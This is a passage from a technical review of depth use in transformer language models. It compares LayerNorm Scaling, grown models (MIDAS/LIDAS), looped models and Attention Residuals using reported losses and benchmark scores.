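Sun and colleagues propose a simple remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of Norm in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. Their theory follows the variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the numbers in the stream. Leaving out constants, and assuming that the updates are unrelated to the stream, it grows in an ordinary pre-norm model as

$$\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_l}\right).$$

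Exponential growth is only an upper bound on the variance, although the paper says that variance grows exponentially. With a starting variance of 1, this equation gives about 1,570 at layer 80, close to $l^2/4$. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives slower, linear growth. The argument that very deep layers turn into identity maps is weaker than it first appears, because it relies on the exponential case.

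LayerNorm Scaling changes the term $1/\sigma_l$ to $1/(\sqrt{l}\,\sigma_l)$, and the variance at layer 80 is then only 80. But it also weakens each layer's input, which makes the layer's update smaller. In this calculation, layer 80's update is 16% of the stream's size without the scaling and 11% with it. If late layers contribute more under LayerNorm Scaling, the reason must be what they learn during training, which the equation does not describe.

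In Sun and colleagues' experiments, LayerNorm Scaling lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 in a model with 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 in one with a billion. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, but that model trained on only 20 billion tokens, or about three per parameter. Better starting weights may provide some of the same benefit. At 250 million parameters, an existing initialisation method reduced perplexity from 21.92 to 20.98, while LayerNorm Scaling reduced it to 20.35.

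Sun and colleagues measured how the remedy affected layer use only in the 130-million-parameter model. With the remedy, the damage from deleting layers was spread more evenly across that model, and deep layers mattered more.

Larger models did not show the same benefit. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. With LayerNorm Scaling, both models reached their best performance at an earlier layer than the ordinary models did, and both had lower depth scores on the measure from Csordás and colleagues. The larger model's loss was almost unchanged, at 1.97 compared with 1.96. On reasoning tests, it scored almost ten points higher on simple artificial tasks but about three points lower on maths word problems.

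LayerNorm Scaling can raise the loss in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares designs with up to 512 layers, each at its best learning rate. Ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers but got worse at 512, while those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. The paper's design, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, had the lowest loss at every depth. A lower loss does not show whether the added layers formed longer chains or a better ensemble.

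### Reusing layers in MoEUT

Chains may also fail because the model needs a fact after the layers that store it have run, as Biran and colleagues' back-patching experiments suggest. A universal transformer avoids this problem by running the same layers repeatedly, so anything they store is available on every pass.

Csordás and colleagues tested MoEUT, a universal transformer with a mixture of experts (many small networks, only a few of which are active for each token). They trained it and an ordinary transformer, each with 244 million parameters, on generated maths problems. They then erased token states in four examples and found that MoEUT used more of its layers than the ordinary transformer did. The number of layers it used also seemed to depend more on the input.

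Like the ordinary transformer, MoEUT used more layers when it was trained to predict only the answers. But even when it was trained to predict the questions too, it used more of its depth than the ordinary transformer, so the architecture and the training objective both seem to matter.

On longer multiplication and division problems than those in training, accuracy was:

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
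|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT did worse than the ordinary transformer when both had to predict the questions, even though it appeared to use more of its layers. So using more depth does not guarantee better generalisation. Four inspected examples are also too few to show how much of the difference in accuracy came from depth.

### Growing a model during training

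Kapl and colleagues trained models to use their depth better without changing the final architecture. They began with a four-layer model and repeatedly copied four layers from the middle, inserted the copies there and continued training. Each copy started out identical to its original but could then learn different things. The largest models finished with 24 ordinary layers. The researchers compared an existing method, MIDAS, with their own variant, LIDAS, which copies the layers around the exact middle.

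The 1.7-billion-parameter LIDAS model reached the same loss, 1.96, as a model trained at full depth from the start, and took 23% less compute to train. It scored 18.6 on maths word problems, compared with 13.8 for the full-depth model. On simple artificial reasoning tasks, such as following "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b" to find c, it scored 47.3, compared with 34.8. After both models had extra training on mathematical text, LIDAS's lead shrank to 1.3 points on the word problems but stayed at about ten points on the artificial tasks.

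Kapl and colleagues also found that, on a variable-assignment task, a tuned lens could read answers from the ordinary model about as accurately at layer 18 as at the end, while accuracy for the grown models kept improving until the last layer. The grown models had higher depth scores too. When Kapl and colleagues applied Csordás and colleagues' test of direct dependence, the third layer of every middle block in the MIDAS model depended on almost all earlier layers. Such dependence is closer to evidence of a chain than a high depth score is.

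In the swapping experiments, the grown models tolerated exchanges of whole four-layer blocks much better than the ordinary model did, but reversing the four layers within a block did more damage. Both results could occur if every block carries out the same short sequence of steps. Even then, the blocks could depend on one another, as the layers of the pointer network do.

These models show that two networks with equal loss can use depth differently. Loss on ordinary text may hardly reflect a model's ability to follow a chain, because predicting few tokens requires this.

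Growth can also lower the loss for a given amount of computation. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that an ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much training compute to match the loss of a grown one at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, and 1.8 times as much at a budget twelve times as large. They report that the grown model at the larger budget, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched GPT-3 13B on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute. The 1.8-fold advantage over an ordinary transformer implies that most of that reduction came from other improvements since 2020.

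Chen, Vegesna and colleagues attribute the gains to having more layers that meaningfully influence the prediction, but they calculate the compute savings from loss. A simpler change, normalising the residual stream between blocks of layers and adding back the output of the early layers, gave a 1.25-fold compute saving.

### Running the same layers again

Looped models reuse layers more fully than grown models do, because the repeated layers keep identical weights. A model that runs 4 layers six times has a nominal depth of 24. Papers on looped models often call this number the effective depth, although it does not measure how much the model uses the repeated layers.

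Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared looped, grown and ordinary models of the same width. One looped model had four separate layers at each end and four in the middle that it ran four times:

| Model | Layers of weights | Layers run | Loss | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Artificial reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
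| Grown (LIDAS) | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| All layers looped twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Middle layers looped | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |
| All layers looped six times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |

With four layers of weights, looping improved every score. With twelve, it raised the score on the artificial tasks but made the loss worse, even though the looped models did twice as much computation per token. The ordinary 24-layer model did no better than the 12-layer one on the artificial tasks, so the gain from looping does not come simply from running more layers. Looping helped least where the model needed to store knowledge, as expected with fewer weights.

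Kapl and colleagues applied the same measures of layer use to the 24-layer ordinary model, LIDAS, the middle-looped model and the fully looped model, which was looped six times. Every measure showed that the looped models, much like LIDAS, relied more on late layers than the ordinary model did. Their residual streams also grew more slowly, and one layer in each group of four drew directly on a broad set of earlier layers. The fully looped model was more sensitive to changes in layer order, while the middle-looped model was about as robust as the grown models.

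More loops do not always lead to more computation. *LoopFormer* (2026) reports that in looped models trained for early exit, the states barely changed from one loop to the next. Its own training method, which keeps short and long runs consistent, avoided this. The measurements show that the state kept changing under this method, but not whether later loops depended on the results of earlier ones.

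Several other studies measure what looping buys in loss. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that run the same number of layers but share their weights to different degrees. If $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters the model uses once and $N_{\text{rec}}$ the number it uses $r$ times, its loss behaves as though it had

$$N_{\text{once}} + r^{0.46} N_{\text{rec}}$$

parameters. Running a block four times is therefore worth about 1.9 separate blocks, although it costs as much computation as four. By this measure, looping is an inefficient way to reduce loss when a model could have separate layers instead. *SMELT* (2026) finds a more moderate optimum for its looped mixture-of-experts models, in which 12 layers of weights and 18 layers run gave the best validation loss among the shapes tested.

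Looping looks better when training data are scarce. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. By adding loops, they matched the best loss of an ordinary transformer with 2.2 times less compute. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), standard models trained on limited text became worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as depth increased. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 73.8% with 24 layers and 70.8% with 48. The deeper models had lower training loss, which suggests overfitting. A looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2% while using as much computation per token as the 48-layer model. In both studies, the benefit may come from having fewer parameters to overfit rather than from longer chains.

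### Choosing what each layer reads

Designs that change the residual connection target the sum $h_0 + u_0 + u_1 + \dots$ that every layer reads. Each update makes up a smaller share of this sum as depth increases. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution and proposes Attention Residuals to prevent it.

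With Attention Residuals, each sublayer chooses how much to read from every earlier one. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to sublayer $l$ as

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l^\top \text{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l^\top \text{Norm}(v_j)\big)},$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier sublayers, and $q_l$ is a vector that the sublayer learns. The weights add up to 1. Suppose there are 40 sources, one with a score of 5 and the rest with a score of 0. The first receives 79% of the weight. In an ordinary sum of 40 unrelated outputs of equal size, it would account for only 2.5% of the squared length.

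A late layer can therefore read one earlier result almost undiluted, which should make long chains easier to learn. It could equally well put most of its weight on the embedding and ignore the other layers, making the network more parallel. The weights show where a layer gets its input, but a large weight does not prove that the input matters to the final answer. Skipping the source and measuring how the layer's output changes would test this more directly.

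Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory. One version uses less by summing the outputs within each block of layers, so later layers can select a block but not a single layer in it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this version, with four transformer layers to a block.

Hyper-connections maintain several residual streams. Each layer reads a mixture of them and writes its output back to all of them. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that this improves pre-training because the streams can carry different combinations of earlier results. The improvement could come from longer chains, or from the extra capacity to keep independent results apart, which would help the four-digit network as much as the pointer network.
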